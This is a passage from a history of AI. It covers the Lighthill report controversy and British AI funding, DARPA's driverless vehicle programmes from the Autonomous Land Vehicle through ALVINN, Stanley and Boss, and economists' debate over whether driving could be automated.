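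Michie's best argument was a comparison from Lighthill's own subject. Aircraft engineers build wind tunnels, but the bridge between aircraft design and the study of bird flight is aerodynamics, the theory that the tunnels help to test. Michie saw robots in the same way, as test equipment for a theory of intelligence, which he admitted was still primitive. Sutherland made much the same case by saying that the B should stand for basic research. He added that only a machine that took its information directly from the world could reveal problems that people had unknowingly solved for machines in advance. Researchers had not realised how messy most images were until they tried real cameras.

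The argument that AI has its own aims answers Lighthill's classification, but not his criticism that the field had made poor progress. Michie listed theorems about search and methods of learning as evidence of progress, and McCarthy pointed to the many ways researchers had found to reduce searches. Neither could show a program that performed well over a wide range of subjects, which Lighthill had stressed was missing.

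In June 1973 the BBC staged a debate at the Royal Institution in London. *BBC TV* (2017), the AIAI, University of Edinburgh page that accompanies the recording, lists the participants as Lighthill, Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. In his notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy asks why anyone should say the field had failed after 25 years when human-level machines might take a long time. He compares chess in AI to the fruit fly in genetics, a simple case that researchers can study cheaply, and asks whether Lighthill would prefer to do genetics on elephants. He also suggests psychoanalysing the decision to have a hydrodynamicist assess AI.

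Lighthill said during the debate that his own field, hydrodynamics, was also to some extent played out. The broadcast included McCarthy's reply that he did not identify AI with his own career, but cut the remark that prompted it. In a letter to the producer, McCarthy (1974) called the editing fair overall but regretted this cut. He thought viewers who knew physics could have judged Lighthill's pessimism about AI by comparing it with his pessimism about hydrodynamics.

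### British funding and the purpose of science

Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and the published version omitted his comments on particular British projects. He predicted that category B would lose prestige and eventually funding through repeated failure. Since he was addressing the body that supplied the funding, the prediction could be partly self-fulfilling.

The editors' overview in the online edition of *Lighthill Report* describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the council that lasted almost a decade. Research continued on a smaller scale. The next attempt at a major programme began with a review meeting in September 1982, whose findings led to AI's inclusion in Alvey, a national programme of computing research. On 16 May 1973, Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute and ten other American researchers from leading laboratories had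 written to Flowers about the report to try to prevent the damage.

It is hard to say how much of the decline Lighthill caused. Even Sutherland, his main opponent in the symposium, thought that Britain had little first-class basic AI research and that much of it was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. He advised against immediately spending a large sum, such as £1 million, and wanted to train young researchers first. According to a study by James Fleck that Agar cites, Edinburgh's AI groups did much research and little teaching, which made them unpopular with departments that had heavy teaching loads. In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, Powell (2023) calls "AI winters" a simplistic name for the periods when funding dried up. In Britain, the council that received Lighthill's sceptical report was already concerned about cost, and the research community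 was itself divided.

Lighthill never accepted that he had harmed the field. In 1982 he told the council's successor body that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, while Michie "moved to the sidelines". That autumn, however, Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that AI there was flourishing less than he claimed.

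Agar interprets the affair as a dispute about what science is for. Throughout his career, Lighthill held that the best research stays close to practical problems. He once delayed an important paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. In the 1982 correspondence quoted by Agar, Lighthill complained that his opponents wanted AI researchers to meddle in brain science, which was doing well without them, while struggling British firms lost their help. Sutherland and McCarthy, by contrast, defended research that seeks general principles and may have no immediate use.

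On Agar's reading, Lighthill found category B so hard to justify because he had defined it by its lack of a useful purpose, and he valued useful purposes above all. But Michie's 1964 survey of British computing had already drawn the field as two blocks joined by a bridge with a question mark on it, and Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his map from there, directly or indirectly. Michie had also helped to launch a company to sell his department's software, so his work was less remote from industry than category B implied. A view about the purpose of science cannot settle whether the combinatorial explosion rules out general-purpose programs, which is a technical question that later programs have largely answered.

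### A doubt about the method and the date

Lighthill did not argue that strong AI was impossible. He came closest when he said that clever software *might* never reproduce the brain's ability to organise itself. The combinatorial explosion does not show that strong AI is impossible in principle either. A human chess player faces the same 35 moves and copes, so the arithmetic shows only that neither people nor machines can succeed by trying every possibility.

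Lighthill's report supports a doubt about the method. He criticised general-purpose programs that relied on logic and search, and he was largely right about them. Even McCarthy wished that the inventors of such schemes would state their hopes more cautiously. The expert systems of the 1980s confirmed Lighthill's view that success depended on detailed knowledge of one subject, but they disappointed their buyers, and a new AI winter followed.

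Lighthill's correspondents had predicted an all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s and machines beyond the human level by 2000. He also doubted these dates. He reported a general view among people who had studied the work that highly general systems able to learn and handle a large store of knowledge would not arrive in the twentieth century, and they did not. He declined to speculate about anything later than 2000, so the progress of the 2020s does not contradict his forecast.

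Lighthill mistook the limits of the knowledge that people wrote into programs for the limits of programs generally. In 1972 he noted that nobody considered learning programs applicable to chess. Deep Blue, in 1997, still fitted his description well, because people had designed its evaluation function and the machine contributed speed. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, did not fit it, because it started with only the rules and trained a neural network by playing against itself. The network learned to score positions, a skill Lighthill had thought only human experience could provide, and to pick out the moves worth examining, which McCarthy had thought more important. AlphaZero then beat the leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second. It also mastered Go and shogi using the same method.

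Learning also overcame the obstacles Lighthill saw in handwriting, speech and translation. To train a network, the computer calculates which small change to each connection would reduce the error on the examples, makes those changes and repeats this many times. It does not have to try every combination of connection strengths, and the trained network can answer without searching through every grouping of stored facts. Language models now converse about almost any subject, an extension of Winograd's work that Lighthill had expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent.

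Neither side foresaw this. Lighthill put neural networks in category C and saw some value in speculative work on how they might recall, classify and generalise. McCarthy thought it implausible that assemblies of nerve cells would learn much without additional organisation, and said that statistical decision theory had proved to have little relevance to AI. Modern machine learning relies heavily on statistics, so McCarthy was further from the truth than Lighthill on this point. But a training method that works for chess, speech and translation is also the kind of general principle that Sutherland and Michie wanted researchers in category B to look for. A funder who supported only separate applications and brain research might not have paid for that work.

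McCarthy judged the limits of conventional engineering better than Lighthill did. He pointed out that an automatic landing system has radio signals to fix its position and a straight runway that is guaranteed to be clear, whereas landing on a dirt strip that might have cows or potholes would require AI. He wrote that driving a car in an uncontrolled environment would be harder still and that the techniques for it were "not nearly ready".

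## DARPA's driverless vehicles, 1984 to 2007

Ten years after McCarthy called the techniques for driving "not nearly ready", the US military tried to speed up their development. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research, made a driverless vehicle one of the goals of Strategic Computing, a programme with a planned budget of about $600 million for 1984 to 1988. The vehicle came to follow a road slowly, and DARPA then lost patience with it. In 2004 the agency tried again with prize money. The best robot that year got stuck after 7.3 miles, but by the end of 2007 six driverless cars had completed a course with stop signs and moving traffic.

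### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Strategic Computing was mainly a plan for faster computers and better AI software. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought it futile to promise particular applications from such uncertain research. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, was willing to promise some, including the Autonomous Land Vehicle. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, this was a large part of why he succeeded in selling the programme to Washington.

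The 1983 plan included a timetable, reprinted in the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002). The vehicle was to drive on roads at up to 10 km/h in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990, and off-road at 5 km/h in 1987 and 10 km/h by 1989. It had to cope with shadows, changing light and obstacles, and carry all its own computers.

Martin Marietta, a defence company later absorbed into Lockheed Martin, built the vehicle in nine months and filled it with six racks of computers. FlightGlobal compares it to a motorhome and says its electronics needed dry ice to keep them cool. The vehicle gave its first road-following demonstration in May 1985. *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (1987), by Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, describes software that separated road from non-road in the camera image, traced the boundary between them, and converted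 that boundary into positions on the ground ahead. Programmers had to decide in advance what would distinguish a road from its surroundings.

DARPA stopped the demonstrations in 1988, two years before the vehicle was due to reach 80 km/h. Budgets had tightened, and Jacob Schwartz had taken over the computing office the year before. He thought most AI was not ready for applications and cut its funding sharply. Kahn's objection looks sound in hindsight, because yearly demonstrations reward engineers for whatever works on the test road that year, even if it will not work on any other road.

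### Dickmanns's vans and ALVINN

In Germany, Ernst Dickmanns of the Bundeswehr University Munich started similar work at about the same time without knowing of the American project. According to Dickmanns (2002), the Americans came from computer science and AI and emphasised special computers and software for vision, whereas he came from control engineering, the discipline behind autopilots, and used ordinary microprocessors.

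His programs kept a running estimate of the road's curvature and the van's position in its lane. They used it to predict where the lane markings would appear in the next camera image and searched only small areas around those points, which made the computing manageable. They then corrected the estimate using any difference between the predicted and actual positions. By 1987 a van could drive at about 60 miles an hour on an empty stretch of autobahn, and in 1995 a passenger car from the same group did most of the driving on a trip between Munich and Denmark.

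Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University wanted a system that would learn which features of a road mattered. His paper *ALVINN* described a neural network that steered the university's converted Chevrolet van. The first version took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a coarser laser image of distances, and a signal for whether the road had just been lighter or darker than its surroundings. It learned from 1,200 artificial pictures of roads and then drove the van at half a metre a second along a 400-metre path through campus woods. A program written by hand at the same university was twice as fast on a more powerful computer, but had taken many months to develop. Once Pomerleau had a program to draw the artificial roads, the network trained in half an hour.

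The artificial pictures caused trouble, however. A network that had seen only gentle bends in training became confused on a sharp one. The solution, which Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, set out, was to let the network learn from a human driver. This version was much smaller. It had 960 inputs, one for each point of the camera image, 5 units in the middle layer and 30 outputs, which ran from sharp left to sharp right. The connections numbered only

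960 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 4,950.

While a person drove at about 4 miles an hour, the computer took each camera image as an example and the person's steering as the right answer. It did not train the network to switch on a single output. The target for each output was

e^(−d²/10),

where *d* is the distance, counted in output units, from the correct direction. The result is a smooth hill of activity that peaks at the right steering angle, so that two slightly different views of a road call for only slightly different answers. To steer, the computer took the centre of the hill.

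A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so imitation alone would give the network no examples of recovering from a mistake. Pomerleau therefore had the computer shift each image sideways in steps of 25 centimetres, seven to the left and seven to the right, and pair each shifted image with the steering needed to return the van to the centre. A long straight could also undo what the network had learned about bends, so the computer kept 200 examples in memory and mostly discarded those that the network already handled well. After about five minutes of training, the network could drive on stretches of the same road that it had never seen, at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed.

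Hubert Dreyfus had argued that an interviewer could not collect a skilled person's tacit knowledge, but ALVINN acquired some of it without anyone asking the driver for rules. On a two-lane highway, the network's middle units came to respond to the painted lines, while on a single-lane path they responded to the road's edges. But steering was a small part of driving, and the network did nothing else. Each trained network suited one kind of road, and runs ended after at most half a mile, at the end of the road or a difficult junction. Pomerleau criticised Dickmanns for giving up generality to gain speed. ALVINN's generality lay in its training method, which could produce a network for a new kind of road in minutes.

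The most famous drive of the period used RALPH, the system that replaced ALVINN. In Crowe (2015), *Back to the Future*, Todd Jochem, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, recalls that Pomerleau abandoned ALVINN because it was too slow to train and did not perform well enough in all light and weather. Within a few months Pomerleau had written RALPH, which located the centre of the lane from anything that ran along it, including markings, ruts and oil stains. On 23 July 1995 the two men set out from Pittsburgh for San Diego in a minivan fitted with less than $20,000 of equipment and software. RALPH steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2 per cent.

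That figure covers only steering, because the researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*. They also took the wheel when the program failed in low sun, in shadows or on fresh tarmac without markings. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), the team thought at the time that fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away. In 2015 Pomerleau thought commercial vehicles were another five or ten years away, and that the old forecast was not far wrong.

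### The contests of 2004, 2005 and 2007

A car that steers itself for 98.2 per cent of the way would still need a person to steer for about 2.4 miles of a 132-mile journey. DARPA's new desert contests allowed no human help, so they were a much harder test of reliability than the 1995 drive, even though there was no traffic.

Congress had called for a third of the military's ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) reports a consensus that existing research programmes would not meet this goal. DARPA announced its first Grand Challenge in 2003, with a prize of $1 million, and doubled the prize for the second.

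| Contest | Course | Starters | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | Sandstorm, 7.3 miles |
| 8 October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | Stanley, 6 h 53 min 58 s |
| 3 November 2007 | 53 miles (85 km) of streets, with traffic | 11 | 6, of which 3 without human help | Boss, 4 h 10 min 20 s |

The first result was weak evidence of what robots could do, although the magazine feature *Say Hello to Stanley* describes it as a humiliation for the whole of robotics. DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically complete the course, so the robots needed better software more than better vehicles, and software can improve quickly. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a similar course, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Sandstorm and H1ghlander, both from Carnegie Mellon, finished minutes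 behind the winner.

### How Stanley worked

Stanley was a Volkswagen Touareg with sensors on its roof and six computers in its boot. Sebastian Thrun, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, led the team that built it. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) explain in *Stanley* how the car worked and how much the organisers had done in advance. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of 2,935 points that marked out a corridor between 3 and 30 metres wide, with a speed limit for every stretch. Because the route was already set, Stanley's task was to find the road inside the corridor, avoid obstacles and select a safe speed.

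The software first estimated the car's position, updating it a hundred times a second by combining GPS with readings from motion sensors and the wheels. When the GPS signal dropped out, the software assumed that the car was moving in the direction it pointed. In one test on a paved road, the estimate was only 1.7 metres out after 1.3 kilometres without GPS.

Five laser range finders scanned the ground ahead at different angles, each measuring 181 distances per sweep. As the car moved, the sweeps built up a three-dimensional picture, which the software divided into a grid. The software marked a square as an obstacle if two nearby points in it differed in height by more than a set limit, such as 15 centimetres. It marked squares with readings but no such pair as drivable, and squares with no readings as unknown.

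At first this test worked badly. The two points often came from different moments, and small errors in the car's estimated tilt crept in between them. An error of half a degree moves a point 30 metres ahead up or down by

30 × tan 0.5° ≈ 0.26 metres,

which is enough to make flat ground look like a wall. In the team's reference data, the software marked 12.6 per cent of the drivable ground as obstacles. Equipment accurate enough to avoid such errors would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

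The team found a cheaper answer when they saw that the error grew with the time between the two readings. They treated each height difference as uncertain, with a variance proportional to that time, and had the software mark an obstacle only if

P(height difference > δ) > α,

where δ is the height limit and α is a threshold for how probable the obstacle must be. A step of 20 centimetres between two simultaneous readings is probably a rock. The same step between readings some time apart may come from nothing more than a bump under the wheels.

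The team again used a human driver to tune δ, α and the other settings. The driver kept to clear ground, and the software labelled the squares under the car as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles. It then changed one setting at a time and kept the changes that brought its output closer to these labels. Many of the obstacle labels were wrong, because the desert beside a track is often flat, but they were good enough for tuning. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground marked as obstacles fell from 12.6 to 0.002 per cent, while the software marked obstacles beside the road at almost the same rate as before.

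The lasers detected obstacles reliably only to about 22 metres, which was enough for 25 miles an hour. The team estimated that Stanley would need to reach 35. A camera could see 70 metres or more, but the colour of drivable ground changes with the surface, the light and the dust on the lens, so no fixed description of it would work all day. Stanley's software therefore used the lasers to teach the camera:

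1. It picked out a patch of ground 10 to 20 metres ahead that the lasers had found drivable.
2. It located the same patch in the camera image and summarised its colours as a few clusters, each with an average and a spread.
3. It compared these with clusters from earlier images, adjusted any that were close and added new ones for unfamiliar colours. When the memory was full, it dropped the cluster with the fewest pixels behind it.
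4. It marked the rest of the image as drivable where the colours were close to a stored cluster and the area connected to the original patch.

When Stanley moved from tarmac to grass in one test, the software adapted in less than a second. Before Stanley reached the grass, the software had marked it as undrivable, because the lasers had not yet supplied any examples of it. The team therefore used the camera only to control speed. If the camera showed no clear path for 40 metres ahead, Stanley slowed to 25 miles an hour and relied on the lasers.

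Steering followed a short formula. The planning software chose a path, preferring the middle of the road because most desert obstacles lie at the sides, and the front wheels turned to the angle

ψ + arctan(*kx*/*u*).

Here ψ is the direction of the path relative to the car, *x* is the distance from the path, *u* is the speed and *k* sets how strongly the car corrects. The car steers back more gently at higher speeds. With *k* equal to 1, a car one metre off a straight path turns its wheels by about 27 degrees at 2 metres a second and 6 degrees at 10 metres a second.

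Stanley always drove at the lowest of three recommended speeds. The first was based on DARPA's speed limits and the sharpness of the bends, the second came from a program that checked for faults such as a lost GPS signal, and the third depended on how rough the ground was. The team had found that the shock from a bump is roughly proportional to the car's speed. After a severe jolt, Stanley slowed to a speed at which the same bump would have stayed just within a set shock limit, then sped up gradually with distance. This came too late for the first rut but helped with later ones, since ruts tend to come in groups. The team set the shock limit and the rate of speeding up from recordings of a person driving over rough terrain.

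Ground conditions slowed Stanley on 18.1 per cent of the course, and the camera slowed it on 13.1 per cent. Without the camera, the car would have had to keep to 25 miles an hour throughout, and the team calculated that it would have finished in about 7 hours 5 minutes, possibly behind Sandstorm. Early in the race, the laser data stalled 17 times and put imaginary obstacles on the map. Stanley swerved significantly around four of them, once driving briefly onto the bank beside the road. It could not have won by following the file of points. In Beer Bottle Pass, the hardest section, it drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre line, and the team suspected that driving along the centre line would have been fatal in many places.

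Testing had been as important as any single technique. In December 2004 a person had to intervene about once a mile, but by July 2005 only once every 20 miles. The vehicle drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying rounds without a failure.

### What Boss added for traffic

The other robots were the only moving objects on the desert course, and when one caught up with another, DARPA stopped the slower one so that the faster only had to pass a stationary vehicle. Thrun and colleagues called the absence of moving traffic the most important gap in the result and wrote that Stanley was "unable to navigate in traffic". DARPA held its next contest, the Urban Challenge, on a former air base in Victorville, California, where the cars had to obey the state's driving rules among ten other robots and about 50 cars with human drivers.

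Carnegie Mellon won with Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe developed with General Motors and other companies. Boss used lasers and radars to distinguish moving objects from fixed ones. When an object had moved for about 0.4 seconds, the software classed it as a moving vehicle. It kept that label until the object had been still for about ten seconds, so a car pausing at a stop sign still counted as a vehicle. On roads, the software predicted that each vehicle would follow its lane, and at junctions it made a separate prediction for each way the vehicle might go.

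At a junction with several stop signs, the car that arrives first goes first. Boss's software determined the order by monitoring a small zone behind each stop line and noting when a front bumper first entered it. Tracking each car through the junction would have been unreliable, because vehicles intermittently disappeared from the sensor data. If two cars arrived almost together, the software gave priority to the one on the right.

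Joining or crossing moving traffic called for a calculation of time. The gap that Boss needed was

T(required) = T(action) + T(delay) + T(spacing),

the time to complete the manoeuvre, plus the delay in its own systems, plus a safety margin of about a second. Suppose the manoeuvre takes 5 seconds and the delay is half a second, so that Boss needs 6.5 seconds. A car 60 metres away at 10 metres a second will arrive in 6, and Boss must wait. The software assumed that other cars were going somewhat faster than measured, and the gap had to stay open for a full second before Boss moved.

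Boss planned its route using a map that gave each stretch of road a score. When it found a road blocked, it added a penalty to that stretch's score and planned again. The penalty halved at regular intervals, so Boss would eventually return to check whether the road had cleared. When the car got stuck, it tried a series of increasingly drastic manoeuvres. If it had moved less than a metre in five minutes, it picked a nearby spot at random and drove there.

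Urmson and colleagues attribute much of the victory to this persistence, and they describe mistakes from which Boss had to recover. In a qualifying round, it stopped for about a minute because its software had registered dust as an obstacle. During the final, it swerved away from an oncoming robot whose direction it had misjudged and stopped too close to a wall to move. It escaped when its estimate of its position happened to shift by two centimetres. It also made two unnecessary U-turns, which added two miles, but still beat Stanford's new car, Junior, by about 19 minutes.

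Boss had almost no information about what objects were. It would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car, although any driver knows that the car is more likely to move. That knowledge is close to the sense of relevance that Dreyfus thought programs would lack. Boss managed without it because lasers measured distances directly and the course contained few kinds of object.

### What the contests left out

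The Urban Challenge had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and the teams did not have to deal with dense traffic or varied weather. DARPA also gave them a map file of the roads, which Boss's team checked against aerial photographs. Boss depended on the map being accurate. When the team drew some lanes wrongly for a qualifying run, the software predicted that other cars were about to enter Boss's lane, and Boss stopped for about 20 seconds on a clear road. A car for public use would need accurate maps of whole cities or the ability to drive without them.

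The contests also lasted only a few hours. The six finishers of 2007 covered a little over 300 miles between them, while Americans then drove roughly 70 million miles for each road death. Success over such a short distance is very weak evidence of how a car will handle rare and dangerous events. Boss's team had tested the car for more than 3,000 kilometres and against more than 250 planned situations. They still warned that it was too easy to "teach to the test", and they knew of no method that could prove such a car safe.

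Participants were proud of the results and mostly cautious about them. In *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge* (2006), Thrun called the desert race the most significant event in robotics in more than a decade. In *A Personal Account of the Development of Stanley* (2006), he claimed it as a success for AI. In Stanford's report on Junior, Montemerlo (2008) looked forward to safer roads in the United States, where more than 40,000 people a year died in traffic accidents. Urmson and colleagues expected a bright future for driverless vehicles before too long. In *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, Campbell, How and Murray described rapid progress over 30 years and long-term research problems still to solve.

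The contests disproved the view, which some economists had recently put in print, that computers could not handle driving in traffic, but they did not show when a car could do so on any street without supervision. They also did not show that one school of AI was right. Programmers wrote most of the software for Stanley and Boss by hand, as Dickmanns had done, and Stanley's team used machine learning where they could not specify the answer themselves, as Pomerleau had.

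Boss's team estimated that the car might have requested human help three times during the final, and that this help would have saved about 15 minutes and made much of its complicated recovery software unnecessary. Driverless taxi companies later adopted the same idea as remote assistance, in which staff advise a car from a distance when its software is uncertain how to proceed.

### Google's car project

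The people who had built the contest cars soon moved to industry. In 2009 Google started a driverless car project under Thrun and recruited Urmson, who had been technical director of Boss's team, and Montemerlo, who had led the software work on Stanley. Google's founders set the engineers a target of driving 100,000 miles on public roads and completing ten difficult Californian routes of 100 miles each without a person taking over. This target addressed two of the contests' limitations, their closed courses and short distances. In October 2010 Google announced the project and said its cars had driven more than 140,000 miles with a trained driver behind the wheel.

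## The economists who said driving could not be automated

While engineers were building the contest cars, economists were using driving as an example of work that computers could not take over. David Autor and Frank Levy of MIT and Richard Murnane of Harvard introduced the example to help explain why the spread of computers had raised the demand for educated workers. Like Hubert Dreyfus, they started from the premise that skilled people cannot state the rules they follow, but they took it from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. "We can know more than we can tell," Polanyi wrote in 1966, and he gave a driver's skill as one example. Google's announcement in October 2010 led other economists to reconsider whether driving could be automated.

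### Routine and non-routine tasks

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, treated each job as a bundle of tasks and asked which of them a computer could do. They called a task *routine* if a machine can carry it out by following explicit programmed rules, as when a robot moves a windscreen into place on an assembly line. They called it *non-routine* if nobody understands its rules well enough to write them as computer code. Two of their examples were driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque, both of which most adults find easy. They also divided tasks into mental and manual, which gave four groups, and they made a prediction for each.

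| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Record-keeping, calculation: computers replace workers | Diagnosis, legal writing, managing people: computers make workers more productive |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace workers | Truck driving, cleaning: computers have little effect |

They expressed the economic side of the argument in a formula for total output,

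*Q* = (*R* + *C*)^(1−β) × *N*^β,

where *R* is routine labour, *C* is computing, *N* is non-routine labour, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much non-routine work matters. Routine labour and computing are simply added together, so either can replace the other, and a clerk can earn no more than a computer that does the same work costs. Non-routine labour multiplies the result, so it becomes more valuable as computing gets cheaper. If β is one half and the price of computing halves, the routine wage halves and the non-routine wage doubles. The formula mainly concerned clerks and managers. Truck drivers were largely outside it, because the three economists expected computers neither to replace them nor to help them much.

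The model fitted the past well. American job descriptions and employment records from 1960 to 1998 showed routine work shrinking from the 1970s onwards while non-routine mental work grew. These changes were greatest in the industries that adopted computers fastest. The economists estimated that the model could explain 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

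These records showed what computers had already done, so they could not show which tasks would remain non-routine. Autor and his co-authors knew this and wrote that programmers could not "at present" describe the skills that driving needs. Their example of the cheque was already doubtful, because in 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues, then at AT&T, had reported that a system built around their neural network was reading several million cheques a day.

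### A left turn against oncoming traffic

Levy and Murnane (2004) presented the argument to general readers in *The New Division of Labor*. The argument's best-known example, from their chapter on why people still matter, is a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic, who has to deal with a constant stream of sights, sounds and sensations of touch. They wrote that a programmer could supply a camera and other sensors, but that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce what the driver does.

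They set out the reasoning more fully in Levy and Murnane (2005), *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*. A computer can replace a person at a task if two conditions hold:

1. Someone can put the necessary information into a form that a computer can use.
2. Someone can express the processing of that information as rules.

The rules can be *deductive* or *inductive*. Deductive rules follow from the logic of the task, as when an airport kiosk checks that a credit card matches a booking. Inductive rules come from fitting a statistical model or a neural network to past cases. Levy and Murnane's example was software from the American mortgage company Fannie Mae. Its statisticians took a large sample of approved mortgages and estimated how well each of fourteen items on the application form predicted a default within four years. Mortgage brokers then used the resulting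 equation to judge new applicants.

Levy and Murnane ranked tasks by how hard they were to program. The easiest were doing arithmetic and issuing boarding passes, followed by assessing mortgage risk and recognising a spoken name. The hardest, including making a left turn and writing a legal brief, had rules that neither programmers nor machine learning could find. They had therefore considered machine learning, but thought driving was too complex for it. ALVINN, however, had learned to steer a van from examples more than ten years earlier.

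The economists called driving enormously difficult to automate "at present", not impossible, and expected the boundary between human and computer work to shift as computer scientists made progress. In the terms used for strong AI, they doubted the method and the date. Later writers often quoted the example without these qualifications.

### Brynjolfsson and McAfee change their minds

In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both of MIT, compared the left-turn passage with Google's announcement. They agreed that the first DARPA race, in 2004, had supported Levy and Murnane. But six years later, Google's cars had driven more than 1,000 miles with no human involvement and more than 140,000 with minor help from the person behind the wheel. They concluded that the challenge of driving on populated roads "has largely been met". WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against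 The Machine'?* reprints the comparison.

The evidence was too thin to show that driving could be automated. Google's cars had left the test track, and the Los Angeles Times' *Google is testing self-driving cars* (2010) mentions Lombard Street in San Francisco and Hollywood Boulevard among the places they had been. But at the 2007 American death rate, there was one road death for about every 70 million miles people drove, about 500 times the 140,000 miles Google's cars had covered. Google was itself cautious in *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels* (2012), which reported 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident but added that "there's still a long road ahead".

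In the summer of 2012 Brynjolfsson and McAfee rode in one of Google's driverless cars, a trip they described in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). McAfee also discussed it in an interview with Mangu-Ward, *Will They Take Our Jobs?*. At highway speed, the Google employee at the wheel pressed a large red button on the dashboard and took both hands and feet off the controls. McAfee was frightened at first, then fascinated, and finally bored, because the car kept to 55 miles an hour and never weaved between lanes. The ride was good evidence that the car could follow a highway smoothly, but it didn't test whether the car could turn left against oncoming traffic.

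Brynjolfsson and McAfee explained their surprise by the steady doubling of computer power. In an old story, an inventor asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The amounts become absurd only on the second half of the board. If computer power doubles every 18 months and the count starts in 1958, when American statisticians first listed information technology as a type of investment, the first half of the board ends in

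1958 + 32 × 1.5 = 2006.

On this view, driverless cars were among the first products of the second half. But the starting year is arbitrary, and the calculation leaves out how much computing a car needs. Computer power would have doubled about once in the nineteen months between DARPA's two desert races, while the best distance rose from 7.3 miles to the full 132. Better software and more testing must account for most of that improvement. Brynjolfsson and McAfee themselves cited a similar case, in which fifteen years of faster processors brought a 1,000-fold gain on a standard optimisation problem and better algorithms brought a 43,000-fold gain over the same period.

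The newspaper columnist John Naughton wrote in *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* that ten years earlier he would confidently have said that computers could not drive in a crowded city. He now thought people urgently needed to revise such assumptions, but he did not expect autonomous vehicles on the roads "any time soon".

### Frey and Osborne's estimates

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford, quantified the change of view in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They quoted the left-turn passage, cited Google's cars as evidence against it, and gave up the assumption that non-routine work was safe from automation. They assumed instead that computers could do almost any task for which enough data existed, except those that needed creativity, social skill or delicate handling of objects in awkward surroundings.

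Their method had four steps:

1. They took 702 American occupations and the government's descriptions of what each involves.
2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of the occupations as automatable or not, choosing those they felt surest about.
3. They trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine scores for each occupation, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion.
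4. They used the model to give all 702 occupations a probability of automation.

Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was in occupations with a probability of automation above 70 per cent. They thought that computers might be able to do these jobs within "a decade or two". They put the probability at 89 per cent for taxi drivers and chauffeurs and 79 per cent for drivers of heavy trucks.

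These percentages look more precise than they are. Frey and Osborne trained the model on opinions about 70 occupations, not on records of automation. None of the nine scores measures how often a worker meets something unexpected, which is the main difficulty in driving. Taxi driving gets a high probability of automation largely because it needs little originality or persuasion. Frey and Osborne also did not forecast how many jobs would disappear, since that depends on wages, regulation and public acceptance as well.

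Meyer and Sveikauskas (2015), two economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reviewed *The Second Machine Age* in *Smart machines and the future U.S. workforce*. They accepted that recent progress had undermined the view of computers as fit only for routine work, but thought the advances described in the book might not directly affect workers in most jobs over the next 25 years. They also wished the book had examined occupations systematically, as Frey and Osborne had.

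### Autor's two ways around tacit knowledge

Autor, who had helped devise the task model, defended a revised version of it in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), a paper for a Federal Reserve conference. He agreed that computers had entered areas that had seemed off limits a few years before, including driving. He argued that engineers had two ways to automate a task whose rules nobody could state.

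He called one of them *environmental control*, which means simplifying the surroundings until the machine no longer needs human flexibility. Robots fit windscreens in car factories, where every car arrives in the same position, but people still replace broken windscreens, because each repair is different. In some Amazon warehouses, robots from Kiva Systems carried whole shelves across a flat floor to workers, who picked out the goods by hand.

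Autor put Google's car in the same category, likening it to "a train running on invisible tracks". Engineers had prepared maps showing the exact position of roads, signals and signs, and the car compared its sensor readings with them. If the street differed from the map, because of a detour or a police officer directing traffic, the car signalled for its human operator to take over.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee had written that Google succeeded without taking any shortcuts, yet they too gave much of the credit to the company's map data. The Next Web's *Google has self-driving cars… Self-driving cars!* (2010) reports that people drove the routes beforehand to collect the data. Autor was right that this removed much of the difficulty, but his comparison with a train goes too far, because no map shows where the other cars are. Each time it turned left across traffic, the car had to detect approaching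 vehicles and judge whether it had time to go.

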